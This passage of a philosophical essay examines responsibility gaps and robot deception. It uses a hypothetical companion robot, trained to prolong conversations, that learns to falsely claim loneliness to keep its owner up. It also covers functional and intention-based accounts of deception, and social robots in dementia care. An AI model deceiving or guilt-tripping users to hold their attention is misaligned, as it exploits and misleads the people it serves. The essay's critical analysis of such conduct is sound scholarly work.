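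Some harms cannot be foreseen even in this broader sense. A companion robot might learn that a certain hum keeps one owner in the room. Her late husband hummed the same way, and she comes to believe he is somehow present. No reasonable test would have covered this. If the company has no warning, Matthias seems right that nobody is to blame.

### Whether such a gap matters

Matthias himself accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. If a remotely driven Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm because its radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody blames the technician on Earth, and society bears the cost. The philosopher Peter Königs argues that autonomous robots do create responsibility gaps, but that the gaps need not be a problem.

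Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers nobody. The disagreement may be partly about the word “gap”. If it means only a harm for which nobody is to blame, then every pure accident involves one, but if it means that someone ought to answer for the harm and nobody can, then a gap is a problem by definition.

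Others deny that there is a gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, regards responsibility as a flexible practice that can take in new technologies. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that the harms are either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. For them, the important question is whether people have built the machine so that its risks are morally acceptable. On this view, the developer is indirectly to blame for the plea in the goodnight line if she ignored a foreseeable danger of pleading, while the hum is a blameless accident.

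*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 handbook chapter, argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes replacing it with two others, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that there can be gaps in culpability, but compare them to those in ordinary engineering. A bridge can collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has settled what reasonable precautions are for artificial intelligence, and that engineers should not decide this alone.

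The comparison with bridges is also misleading for version B, because a collapsed bridge has failed to do what its builders wanted, while a robot that talks its owner into staying up has done what its training rewarded. The company therefore cannot treat the plea as a freak breakdown.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Letting a machine take over a choice has some appeal when every option involves a serious moral loss, but a company can stop its robot from pleading at bedtime without such a loss.

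### Owing an answer without being at fault

A blameless developer may still owe the owner something. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), the philosopher Trystan Goetze argues that people who design autonomous systems are morally entangled with what those systems do, and should take responsibility for the results even when they are not at fault. A parent whose toddler breaks a neighbour's window is in a similar position. She should apologise and offer to help, even if she supervised the child properly.

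In the case of the hum, the company could explain to the owner and her family what the robot had learned, change its behaviour and help her cope with the discovery. These steps would provide the accountability that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe without pretending that someone is culpable. They would not be enough in version B if the company had ignored a foreseeable danger. Apologising is easier than investigating, and a company might express regret for what its robot did rather than admit that it never tested what the robot said at bedtime.

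Large companies may also be able to refuse to answer. Nearly twenty years after his article, Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. A robot company that wants to explain itself needs records of what it rewarded and what the robot learned to say, which it could have kept even if it could not predict the robot's remarks.

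## The view that a robot can itself deceive and bear part of the responsibility

If a company cannot explain why its robot claimed to be lonely, the owner may become angry with the robot. Some philosophers think this anger need not be a mistake. Their weakest claim is that a robot can itself deceive, rather than just be a tool that a person uses to deceive. A stronger claim is that it can be accountable in some limited sense, and the strongest is that it can deserve blame. A robot could deceive without being accountable or blameworthy, just as a cat that cries for food after being fed may well deceive its owners without being guilty of anything.

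### The motive behind a sentence

Sætra regards the robot as a tool because it serves a goal that its designer fixed. Isaac and Bridewell's (2014) account of deceptive speech, in *Mindreading Deception in Dialog*, does not depend on where the speaker's goals come from. They start with a listener deciding how to respond to something she believes is false. She might gently correct someone who is honestly mistaken, but she would want to know what a liar was after. Isaac and Bridewell argue that the liar differs in having an ulterior motive, a goal with higher priority than those the conversation implies. Speakers normally aim to say only what they believe, and other people rely on this.

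Bridewell and Isaac, in *Reasoning About Deceit*, give the example of a used-car salesman who says that a car's wheels are in great condition. If he thinks the wheels are poor, he is lying. If he doesn't know what condition they are in, he is bullshitting. If the wheels are fine but he mentions them to distract the buyer from other faults, he is paltering, which means deceiving with the truth. In each case, selling the car matters more to him than the norms of honest conversation. A salesman who mistakenly believes that bad wheels are good is not deceiving the buyer in this sense, although the buyer ends up with a false belief.

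A speaker can deceive without intending to cause a false belief, since that is only one possible ulterior motive. A robot could therefore deceive its owner without wanting her to believe anything, if keeping her in the room took priority over telling the truth. Its goodnight line might not be a lie, because the robot may have no information about whether it can be lonely. The line could instead be bullshit, or what Isaac and Bridewell call pandering, which is saying something only because the listener wants to hear it.

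Isaac and Bridewell also say that to recognise deceivers, a machine would have to represent its own beliefs and other people's, what other people do not know, and what they want, including what they want someone else to believe. A machine could probably deceive with less than this, but it would need a goal that steers what it says and a norm of truthfulness that the goal can override.

The robot in version A has neither, only a rule that links the word "goodnight" to a recording, so any ulterior motive is the designer's. The imaginary robot in version C clearly has the goal. Version B is harder to classify, because the robot may have acquired only a habit of producing sentences that once earned high scores, and it is disputed whether such training gives a robot goals. A tester could look for evidence by varying the circumstances. If the robot described itself accurately when nothing was at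 stake, pleaded when someone was about to leave, and switched to flattery when pleading failed, keeping people in the room would seem to function as a goal that takes priority over telling the truth.

A salesman who wants a sale only because his manager does can still deceive the buyer. Similarly, a robot with only executive autonomy could deceive, even if people had set every final goal it served.

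### Accountability without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders separated accountability from responsibility in a 2004 article, "On the Morality of Artificial Agents". Véliz (2021) reports in *Moral zombies* that they hold an agent morally accountable for an action that causes good or evil if it is the source of that action. To be responsible as well, it must have the right intentional states. They describe artificial agents as a case of "mind-less morality". In their view, such an agent is autonomous partly because it can change its state without directly responding to anything outside it. ElliQ, which starts conversations without waiting for a command, seems to do this.

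On this definition, the robot in version B could be accountable for the plea without being responsible for it. Knowing that the robot is the source can help an engineer decide whether to retrain it, rewrite its instructions or look for tampering. But this kind of accountability is much weaker than what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mean by moral accountability, which is a duty to explain one's reasons. Véliz objects that tornadoes also operate without human help, and that it makes no sense to call something a moral agent unless people can also judge it responsible. She is right that being the source of a harm is not enough to make something a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders could drop the word "moral" and keep most of what is useful in their idea.

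The philosopher Christian List compares artificial agents with groups in "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021). People hold companies responsible for what they do, and List tentatively argues that artificial systems could also qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. The comparison is plausible because a group can reach conclusions that most of its members reject. Suppose three managers of a care home agree to buy a robot only if it is both useful and safe. One thinks it is both, one thinks it is useful but dangerous, and one thinks it is safe but useless. If they vote on each point separately, a majority finds the robot useful and a majority finds it safe, so the home buys it, although two of the three managers oppose the purchase.

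By contrast, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, think it would be unfair to hold a group responsible in its own right. They reason that its members create it to serve their own purposes and deliberately give it a procedure whose results can differ from their individual opinions, and that the group can act only through what its members knowingly do. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that this argument does not fully carry over to robots, because a robot, unlike a group, can at some point act without continuous human control.

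A robot may thus be more independent than a company, but it lacks much of what makes holding a company responsible worthwhile. A company can pay compensation and change its policies, and its staff can explain its actions. A companion robot owns nothing, and any explanation it gave might be as unreliable as the goodnight line.

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) accepts that robots are agents but leaves responsibility with people. He distinguishes several grades of agency, the simplest of which is pursuing a goal within a limited setting and adjusting to the surroundings. More advanced agents also follow rules, and some do so under a supervisor who can stop them or take over. A responsible agent can understand criticism and either defend its actions or change them. Nyholm thinks a self-driving car is a supervised agent but not a responsible one.

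Nyholm also asks who initiated the activity. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. If she rakes leaves because a parent told her to, she is collaborating with the parent, even if she does most of the work. In another example, an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, and the child carries the gun. Nyholm holds the adult responsible, and he thinks people who set a robot's goals and supervise its work are in a similar position. However, the child is excused because of her age, not because the robbery was the adult's idea.

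To identify who is responsible, Nyholm suggests asking who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it and who broadly understands how it works. With a home robot, these questions have different answers. The owner can switch it off and hears everything it says, while the company chose its objective and understands its training. Nyholm accepts that there could be real responsibility gaps if people completely lost control of a robot. A companion robot could come fairly close to this if its maker went bankrupt and nobody monitored or updated it, though its owner could still switch it off.

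### Responding to blame

Nyholm's description of a responsible agent suggests what a robot would need to deserve blame. The philosopher Zac Cogley argues in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* that engineers will have good reason to build such robots. He is writing about future military robots, but his reasoning also applies to companion robots. Human behaviour is too varied for fixed rules to cover, so a socially useful robot has to learn, and moral criticism is an important way people learn. Cogley imagines a state called machine guilt, which would not have to involve pain. It would represent that the robot had done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and would cause the robot to revise its judgement of similar actions.

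Cogley thinks someone deserves blame when blaming them can properly serve its purpose, which is to mark an action as wrong and ask the wrongdoer to admit it. A robot that did wrong, admitted it and changed would therefore deserve blame, at least in the area where it had these abilities. People could disable or destroy it to express condemnation, which might deter other robots or restore trust. Cogley concedes that this may not strictly be punishment if the robot cannot be harmed. But if people make human offenders suffer only to achieve such effects, he thinks it is an advantage that a robot could improve without suffering.

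Søvik (2022), in *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, reaches a similar conclusion by treating responsibility as a matter of degree. He adopts Manuel Vargas's theory that people hold each other responsible to improve behaviour by influencing how others deliberate. Søvik does not think this influence always requires consciousness. For example, a man who leaves the toilet seat up without thinking may, after his wife complains, start putting it down without thinking. A robot that took praise and blame into account could likewise bear some responsibility. To be capable enough for people to call it morally responsible, it would need to know right from wrong in most new situations.

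Suppose the owner tells her robot that it was wrong to keep her up by pretending to be lonely, and it apologises and stops pretending. Both Cogley and Søvik could treat this as a response to blame. But a robot trained to prolong conversations might apologise because apologies also keep people talking, and if it said it felt sorry, it would again be claiming a feeling it lacks. The evidence that it had responded to blame would be more convincing if it also stopped pleading with other people, even though this made its conversations shorter.

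An engineer might achieve the same improvement by retraining the robot. Søvik suggests that "correcting" may be a clearer word than "punishing" for a robot. A sufficiently capable robot could be a suitable target of blame if blame is mainly a way to improve behaviour, but a robot that feels nothing could not be one if blaming someone means thinking they deserve to suffer. Sparrow ruled out robot responsibility for that reason.

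### Values that someone else installed

Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot could have all the abilities Cogley describes and still not be responsible. They observe that critics usually name a capacity that robots lack, and that roboticists then promise to build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore grant their imagined robot every capacity that anyone has thought necessary for moral agency. It is conscious, has emotions, sets goals, recognises moral reasons, and critically reflects on its values, adopting those it finds best supported. They think it still might not be responsible, because it matters how the robot acquired these capacities.

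They rely on Mele's historical view of autonomy and his example of two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she has decided that many other things matter more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what motivates Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Beth now loves working long hours, and when she reflects on her values she endorses them just as Ann would. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since their present psychology is the same in every relevant respect, the difference must lie in how they came to have it.

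Mele's argument also covers agents that, like a new robot, have no earlier values to override. He imagines a devil who creates an agent with certain values already in place. These values are compelled if the agent cannot get rid of them and did not arrange this itself. Mele says the same of agents whose values someone engineers before they have any control over their own minds. Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots:

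1. An agent is autonomous with respect to a value only if the value is not compelled.
2. A robot needs some initial value, such as a reward function to maximise, or it would do nothing and would not even learn.
3. Other people program this value, and the robot cannot get rid of it.
4. So the value is compelled, and the robot is not autonomous with respect to it.
5. So the robot's responsibility for actions rooted in that value is undermined.

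Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that it does not matter whether the robot learns. Learning can make a robot unpredictable even to its designers, but the programmed value still guides what it learns, so versions A and B would be alike in this respect. Even the robot in version C would be excused if its wish for company grew out of a reward that it could not reject.

One difficulty is that a robot able to reflect on all its values and drop the badly supported ones could drop its initial value too. If it can't, Hakli and Mäkelä have not really granted it every capacity that people have. They could answer that Beth can also reflect, but judges her new values by standards that the brainwashers gave her. This is fair, but everyone starts reflecting with standards that came from outside them.

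Another difficulty is that the robot may not value its reward function. In version B, the developer's software used conversation length to adjust the robot, and the finished robot may have no representation of it. If the robot values anything, it values whatever those adjustments produced. Whether it could get rid of those values is a separate question.

Hakli and Mäkelä expect the objection that people also owe their characters to their genes and upbringing. They reply that only the wrong kind of outside influence undermines autonomy. They describe a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he has a crisis, abandons nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. Despite his harsh upbringing, he was able to give up the values it had taught him, which a robot might be unable to do.

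Suppose he has a brother who can never give up their father's values, because their father drilled him from infancy, before he could question anything. The brother meets the same conditions as the robot, so the argument would excuse him too. Some people will accept this, since they already blame people less for crimes that follow a terrible childhood. It is harder to accept if the brother fully understands why killing is wrong and kills anyway.

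The argument may also excuse many people. Hakli and Mäkelä say that compulsion need not come from an intentional agent, so it could come from evolution. Hunger would then be a compelled desire, since nobody chooses it or can get rid of it. Yet someone who steals a poorer person's dinner out of hunger is still to blame, because her other values could have stopped her. A robot that could not shed an initial value might likewise be to blame if it also cared about honesty and could act on that.

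The type of history a robot has still seems important. Gudmunsen (2023) argues in *Artificial Moral Agency* that designed systems generally cannot be responsible because they are not autonomous, and that artificial evolution is the most promising way to create moral agents. Sharkey and Sharkey would still hold people responsible for what an evolved robot did.

In Søvik's more helpful account, people start life without free will, driven by inborn desires or chance. They remember how their choices turned out, and these memories influence later choices. Over time, a self forms that partly causes its own later character. A robot could in principle develop like this. But in version B, training strengthened whichever remarks kept people in the room, and the robot may never have been able to judge whether it was good to learn to plead. If so, its learned history excuses it as much as an engineered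 one would. A robot that could assess what it was learning would be more like the soldier's son than like Beth.

### Whether a robot must be able to feel

Véliz argues that robots cannot be responsible because they lack sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She adapts the philosophers' idea of a zombie, an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie could donate to charity or betray someone, but would feel no empathy or guilt. Véliz argues that it would not be a moral agent, because it could not understand what it means to hurt someone. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they have felt other kinds of pain, but a robot has never felt anything. It might offer to carry a person's shopping, but her aching arms would only trigger an instruction, not give it a reason to help. Véliz adds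 that psychopaths can be highly intelligent and still fail to appreciate morality because they lack moral emotions.

She also claims that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, which was more plausible in 2021 than it is now. If a robot runs on a language model, its owner can explain that talk of loneliness upsets her, and the robot may well stop talking about it. Véliz could reply that the explanation is only another input, and that the robot does not care whether its owner is upset.

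Gudmunsen denies that moral agents have to be conscious, because people can competently judge whether something non-human is a moral agent without knowing whether it is conscious. *Are current AIs moral agents?* also rejects Véliz's consciousness condition, but argues that current AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot bear responsibility.

Deception is a harder case for Véliz than physical injury. An owner who happily believes that her robot loves her may never suffer for it, but the robot has still misled her. Understanding why this is wrong requires understanding that she has a claim to the truth, and it isn't obvious that only a sentient being could understand that. Véliz's best reply is that a robot might know about this claim without caring about it, as a psychopath might. But that would show only that the robot lacked a motive to be honest, not the relevant knowledge,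 and engineers might be able to make it prioritize honesty without making it feel anything.

### Who gains when people blame the robot

Véliz also has a more practical objection: if people wrongly treat algorithms as moral agents, those who designed, commissioned and audited them may escape blame, which would encourage recklessness. *¿Pueden ser responsables las máquinas?*, published in the Spanish-language magazine Letras Libres in 2023, notes that critics have often made this complaint about attempts to hold machines responsible. A robot company could admit that its robot had deceived the owner and imply that nobody else had done anything wrong. If the robot then apologised convincingly, the owner might not pursue the matter. Véliz thinks that punishing a robot would be only for show, since locking it up can only punish it if it values its freedom.

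Cogley replies that several parties can be responsible at once. If programmers or commanders have acted wrongly, they too deserve punishment in proportion to their responsibility. He is right in principle, for the same reason that each of five people who push a car into a river can be fully to blame. But in practice, people may stop looking for other culprits once they have found one. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) gives some reason for optimism, citing research in which people usually blamed third parties such as developers for a robot's deception.

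The objection concerns the effects of blaming robots, so it cannot show that robots never deserve blame. But it is a good reason to insist that companies may not reduce their own share of the blame by blaming the robot. Defenders of robot responsibility can accept this even for version C, because a company whose robot had come to seek companionship for its own sake would still have built the robot and sold it to a lonely person.

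## The view that deception is judged by its effect, whatever anyone's goal

Some writers on robot ethics first ask whether the owner who stays up for her robot came to believe something false and whether that belief harmed her. They consider goals and intentions afterward.

### The dispute over intention

Philosophers more often start with the deceiver. In *Lying and Deception* (2010), Thomas Carson roughly defines deception as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. Sorell and Draper apply a similar idea to robots in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception* (2017), a critique of the UK's principles of robotics. As Sharkey and Sharkey report their view, deception is "the intentional creation of false beliefs", and a robot deceives people only if its design misleads them into taking it for a real human or animal. By this standard, people can use Paro, the robot seal,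 without deceiving anyone. It can comfort a care-home resident who knows that it isn't a seal, and its makers never wanted her to think it was. Sorell and Draper also think that deception in robotics is wrong only when the deceiver wants the other person to do something that serves the deceiver's interests.

Sharkey and Sharkey agree that Paro's manufacturer wanted only a therapeutic object that would remind people of a pet. But some people who hold Paro come to believe that it can think or feel, and Sharkey and Sharkey count this as deception even though nobody intended it. The disagreement is therefore partly about which beliefs matter. Someone could think that deception requires intention, as Sorell and Draper do, and still accept that causing a false belief in Paro's feelings would be deception if it were intended.

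Sharkey and Sharkey's clearest example is an ordinary baby doll, not a robot. Some care homes give these dolls to people with dementia, because they can bring back memories and start conversations. The manufacturers made the dolls as toys, but many residents take theirs for a living infant. They offer it food and are willing to let it have their bed for the night. Sharkey and Sharkey also borrow a distinction from the philosopher Sissela Bok, who thought that lying requires an intention to mislead but deception does not. A passer-by who sincerely gives a tourist the wrong directions isn't lying, but on Bok's view he may still deceive her.

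Sharkey and Sharkey argue that whether a deception is wrong depends on its likely effects on individuals and society. Sparrow took a stricter view in a 2002 article, arguing that an imaginary relationship with a robot is wrong in itself because people have a duty to see the world as it is. Sharkey and Sharkey accept harmless illusions, such as those of a show robot. They also accept some beneficial ones, since robot pets can improve the health and well-being of vulnerable people. They worry more about an owner who believes that a robot cares for her and so neglects her friends, or whose family visits less because she seems to have company. They also worry that people who overrate a robot's understanding will put it in charge of things it can't handle. For example, a robot childminder might not be able to tell whether a child has picked up scissors for a craft project or to poke them into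 a toaster.

There is little evidence of the emotional harms, partly because it would be unethical to leave children with only robots for company as an experiment. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) describes a field study in which older adults in two retirement villages met the humanoid robot Pepper eight times over four weeks. Of the 14 people whose data were analysed, ten saw Pepper both with and without emotional behaviour, and four saw only the unemotional version. The displays of emotion made no apparent difference to how attached people became or how readily they accepted the robot, and attachment was mostly low or medium. But the participants were cognitively healthy, the robot was there to teach them things, and the researchers deliberately kept the deception mild. A robot trained to hold someone's attention every evening might have a stronger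 effect.

The two positions differ on version B, in which the robot learned its plea from being trained to prolong conversations. On Sorell and Draper's view, the robot company has deceived nobody, because nobody there intended the owner to believe anything false. On Sharkey and Sharkey's view, there is deception if she believes that the robot is lonely, and it is wrong if it is likely to harm her. Requiring intention has the awkward consequence that a company would be deceiving people if it wrote the plea to mislead them, but not if it got the same plea and the same income from training. In the second case, Sorell and Draper could still criticise the company for careless testing.

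### Signals that last because they mislead

Sharkey and Sharkey also cite examples of deception in animals. In polluted areas, the black form of the peppered moth came to dominate because predators find it harder to see. The moths intend nothing by their colour, which is a result of evolution. Some lizards, birds and sharks feign death, and some birds and fish use distraction displays to draw predators away from their young. The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis call such cases functional deception in "Towards a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signalling" (2019).

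On a common version of this idea, an animal deceives if it benefits from sending a misleading signal. Brian Skyrms made this more precise in *Signals* (2010). A signal carries misinformation if it raises the probability of something false or lowers the probability of something true. It is deceptive if the sender systematically gains from this at the receiver's expense. Suppose a robot can't feel lonely, but its owner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it can. The goodnight line carries misinformation if it raises her estimate to 40 per cent.

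Fallis and Lewis think this analysis is seriously flawed. One problem is that Skyrms's definition treats even an honest and useful report as misinformation if it raises the probability of something false. Suppose a robot has stopped moving, and its owner thinks a flat battery, a broken motor and a software fault are equally likely. The robot truthfully reports that its battery is fine. If the motor is broken, this report raises the probability of a false explanation, the software fault, from a third to a half.

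Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte propose a different definition in "Deception: A Functional Account" (2018). For them, a signal is deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation, even if the sender gains nothing directly and the receiver loses nothing. A trait's function here is the effect that explains why it has survived. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. The battery report is not deceptive by this test, because the function of such reports is to help people find faults.

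A trained robot fits this account better than a scripted one. In version A, the line is in the program because a designer typed it, and would stay even if every owner ignored it. In version B, the robot kept talking about loneliness because people stayed when it did, so training selected the remark for its effect. The difference isn't perfectly sharp, since a company that tests fifty scripted lines and keeps those that make people stay longest is also selecting for effect.

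The robot's plea is functionally deceptive if owners stayed because they believed that the robot would be lonely, since their false belief then helps explain why the plea survived. If they knew better but felt rude walking out, it survived for another reason. A developer could test this by telling some owners clearly that the robot feels nothing and comparing how long they and other owners stay. If the informed owners believed the developer and the plea worked just as well on them, it would look more like manipulation than deception.

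The animal examples show that deception does not require an intention, but Sharkey and Sharkey also need causing a false belief to be enough. On Artiga and Paternotte's functional account, the examples do not show this. The moth's colour persists because it misleads predators, but misleading people played no part in giving the toy doll its features. The doll is therefore not deceptive on this account when a resident takes it for a baby, although this might change if care homes kept buying dolls because residents made that mistake.

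### Manipulation as carelessness

Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation requires intention. Robert Noggle argued in a 1996 article that to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. An example is trying to make her feel guilty when she has done nothing wrong. On this account, a company that never thought about guilt could not manipulate its customers through guilt.

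Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, instead treats manipulation as a kind of carelessness. A manipulator aims to influence someone without caring whether his method shows her any reasons she has to go along with it. A car salesman manipulates a buyer if he would say whatever works, even if what he says is true, but not if he mentions the car's fuel economy because it is a good reason for her to want the car. The manipulator has to aim at some influence, but he need not intend to exploit her or bypass her reasoning.

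This describes version B well. The company aims to keep people talking, and a minute an owner spends out of guilt adds as much to the score as a minute she enjoys. The objective does not favour remarks that give her a good reason to stay. Unless the company checks in some other way that the remarks do so, it is careless in Klenk's sense, whether or not anyone there imagined a plea of loneliness. The designer in version A is also careless if she chose her line only because it works.

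A host who plays good music so that her guests will stay is not obviously manipulating them, so Klenk's account may seem too broad if it covers her. But a considerate host would stop the music if she noticed that people wanted to go home and felt unable to, which shows that she cares about their reasons. A robot company could show similar concern by asking owners the next morning whether they were glad they had stayed up.

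### Foreseen but not intended

Matthias, who named the responsibility gap, discussed deceptive machines in "Robot Lies in Health Care" (2015). According to Sharkey and Sharkey, he argues that a machine that says "I love you" necessarily involves deception, because it lacks the feeling the words express. But he thinks such deception can be "foreseen but not intended".

Moral philosophers make the same distinction in the doctrine of double effect. A pilot who bombs a munitions factory may foresee, but not intend, the deaths of people living nearby. On the usual version, his lack of intent excuses him only if the good he does is important enough and the deaths are not his means of achieving it.

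The condition about means is a problem for makers of social robots. A resident's false belief that Paro is alive is a side effect if she relaxes because the robot is soft, but it is how the product works if she relaxes because of that belief. Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, suggest that such illusions may be what produces the therapeutic benefit. A manufacturer that knowingly relies on them cannot easily call them unintended.

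Sharkey and Sharkey's foreseeability test avoids this difficulty because it applies whether the false belief was a means or a side effect. For Van Maris and colleagues, the deceiver's awareness that a robot's features will raise false expectations is enough to make the deception intentional.

Sharkey and Sharkey also want manufacturers and sellers to look for harm in advance, as drug companies must, and to provide evidence that a robot does not cause psychological harm or undermine human rights. Uses with babies, young children or vulnerable older people could be forbidden until there was convincing evidence of benefit. Sharkey and Sharkey are less convinced by a proposal from the robotics researcher Scheutz to make robots continually remind people that they are only machines, because people might become attached anyway and the reminders could spoil the comfort that some of them need.

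### The user's part in the illusion

Users also help keep an illusion going. Coeckelbergh (2018), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares social robots to stage magic. The software designer Bruce Tognazzini made a similar comparison in 1993 and drew a rule of honesty from it: a magician may pretend to have supernatural powers during the show but should not claim them outside the theatre. Coeckelbergh thinks Tognazzini's comparison makes the audience too passive. A trick needs someone to watch it and respond, and a companion robot needs someone to treat it as a companion. He therefore describes the designer, the user and the machine as joint performers, and the user as a "co-responsible co-magician".

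Coeckelbergh thinks the designer and the user each have limited responsibility, because neither fully controls the performance. He assigns none to the machine, which he thinks can react to people but cannot answer for itself. In an earlier article, *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, he argued that robots cannot intend to deceive because intention presupposes consciousness, and that their designers seldom have bad intentions, since they usually only want people to accept the robot. In 2018, he proposed that instead of talking about deception, we ask whether a performance is good for the people who take part in it. For instance, a society might welcome friendship with robots for adults but not for young children.

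This approach makes it harder to explain what has gone wrong in the bedtime example. The owner stays up because she thinks the robot will be lonely if she leaves. If it won't be, she has lost half an hour for nothing, however successful the performance was. Coeckelbergh does see a problem if someone claims that the machine really has emotions, and he observes that companies sell robots as magic and hide the tricks. But hiding the tricks also weakens the case for blaming the user, because the owner of a companion robot, unlike a magician's audience, may not know that she is watching a performance.

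An owner who knowingly plays along with a robot helps create the illusion but isn't deceived by it. An owner who believes the robot is lonely may also have contributed to the illusion by chatting to the robot every evening, but without knowing it. Users therefore tend to have the most responsibility where there is the least deception. The exceptions are people who could easily have known better, such as an owner who has read that the robot has no feelings and prefers not to think about it. Even then, her wishful thinking doesn't excuse a company that relied on it.

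### People with dementia and children

People with dementia can often bear little or none of this responsibility. Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 studies in which 558 people with dementia met social robots. Some residents asked how to feed a robot cat. When staff took a robot dog away to clean it and change its battery, one resident screamed and went looking for it. A woman with severe dementia tried to undress a crying baby robot, apparently to check its nappy. Others knew the robots weren't real. One resident remarked that a robot cat had two broken legs, and added that it was a good job it wasn't real. Beliefs could also change from day to day, and one participant saw a robot cat sometimes as a machine and sometimes as a real cat.

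Wang and colleagues distinguish between suspending disbelief willingly, as people do at the theatre, and doing so without realising it. They explain the difference using dual-process theory, which separates fast, automatic judgement from slower, deliberate reasoning. People may automatically take purring as a sign of life, but they normally correct the mistake when they reason about it. Someone with dementia may not make this correction. They are then taking part in the performance without having agreed to it, and cannot share the blame for it.

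Carers often do more to create the illusion. Thirteen of the 26 studies recorded how staff, relatives or researchers described the robot during sessions. In five, these people encouraged the impression that it was alive, and in eight they explained what it was. Some did both. Carers got one resident out of bed by saying that the robot cat was waiting. In a Danish study, staff introduced a robot called Sanne as a floor cleaner seven times and as a cat six times. None of the 26 studies reported a debriefing.

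In a care home, then, much of what Coeckelbergh calls the user's responsibility belongs to the people who deploy the robot. They are not always to blame, since a carer may have good reason not to correct someone who would find the truth upsetting. Wang and colleagues suggest that staff should hint at how the robot works, for example by mentioning the sensors in its whiskers. Staff can go along with a false belief a resident already has, but should avoid encouraging it.

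Young children are in a different position because many of them are good at pretending. A child who serves tea to a robot helps create the performance. But pretending that the robot is thirsty does not teach her that it may record what she tells it, or that a company could exploit her affection to sell her things. Sharkey and Sharkey mention Hello Barbie, an internet-connected doll that a child might confide in without knowing who else would learn her secrets. Her parents are better able to find out, and if they bought the doll, they are partly responsible as its deployers, but they may have to rely on what the seller tells them.

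One study that Wang and colleagues reviewed gave children a better chance to take part knowingly. In a session for preschool children and older residents, a teacher led a storytelling activity with a library book about baby seals. The organisers then put two Paros on a table and asked everyone whether the Paros were living things, baby seals or robots.

### When a misunderstanding counts as deception

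If deception does not require intention, every misunderstanding of a machine might seem to count as deception. People have become attached to robot vacuum cleaners and bomb-disposal robots, which nobody designed to seem alive. If a man thinks his vacuum cleaner hides under the sofa because it is shy, it is odd to say that the cleaner has deceived him. *Digital media and the banalization of deception* uses the term "banal deception" for mechanisms that are an ordinary part of people's experience with media. If these mechanisms also count, deception occurs throughout everyday media use.

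Sharkey and Sharkey can accept that the vacuum cleaner deceives its owner and add that this does no harm, so nobody has to do anything about it. This reply protects manufacturers from absurd complaints, but it means that deception itself matters little to responsibility, since whether anyone has to act now depends on harm.

A better reply is to narrow the definition of deception. A false belief might count only if the robot's appearance or behaviour would lead many people to it, which probably excludes the belief that a vacuum cleaner is shy. The functional account is narrower still, because the misleading effect must help explain why the robot has the feature. It includes the goodnight line in version B if the line survived because owners believed it. Wang and colleagues' distinction excludes people who know that they are pretending. Sharkey and Sharkey's broad definition may still be more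 useful to a care home, because a resident who gives up her bed to a doll needs help even if a narrower definition would not count her case as deception.

### From the effect to the people behind it

If deception is judged by its effect, knowing that a robot has deceived someone does not settle who is to blame. A moth's colouring can deceive predators, for example, though nobody is to blame for it. Sorell and Draper's definition has an advantage here because it requires an intention to deceive, and identifying that intention also identifies the person who had it.

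Sharkey and Sharkey can reply that it is useful to ask whether deception occurred separately from who is responsible for it. A doctor can establish that a patient has swallowed poison before anyone knows whether the poisoning was deliberate or accidental. An investigation that starts with the effect, as some legal tests do, can also continue even if everyone involved denies meaning any harm. But because Sharkey and Sharkey then assign blame by foreseeability, their view cannot by itself close a responsibility gap. The robot that learned to hum like its owner's late husband gave her a false belief that may hurt her, and no developer could reasonably have been expected to foresee it.

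The functional account helps by directing attention to whoever keeps a misleading signal in place. Unlike a moth, which cannot choose another colour, a company can retrain its robot. Before the company knows why the plea works, it is at most careless. If it learns that people stay because they believe the robot is lonely, and keeps the plea for that reason, it intends them to go on believing it. It also profits from the belief, and Sorell and Draper think that kind of motive makes deception wrong. They could object that the owner does not take the robot for a real human or animal, but that seems a poor reason to excuse the company.

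## Whether a robot that learns sets its own goals

A company that keeps a robot's plea because it prolongs conversations is pursuing a goal. It is less clear whether the robot has a goal too. Pianca and Santucci treat a robot's independence as a matter of degree. A robot may learn how to do an assigned task, choose among several assigned tasks, discover new tasks, or set its own final goals.

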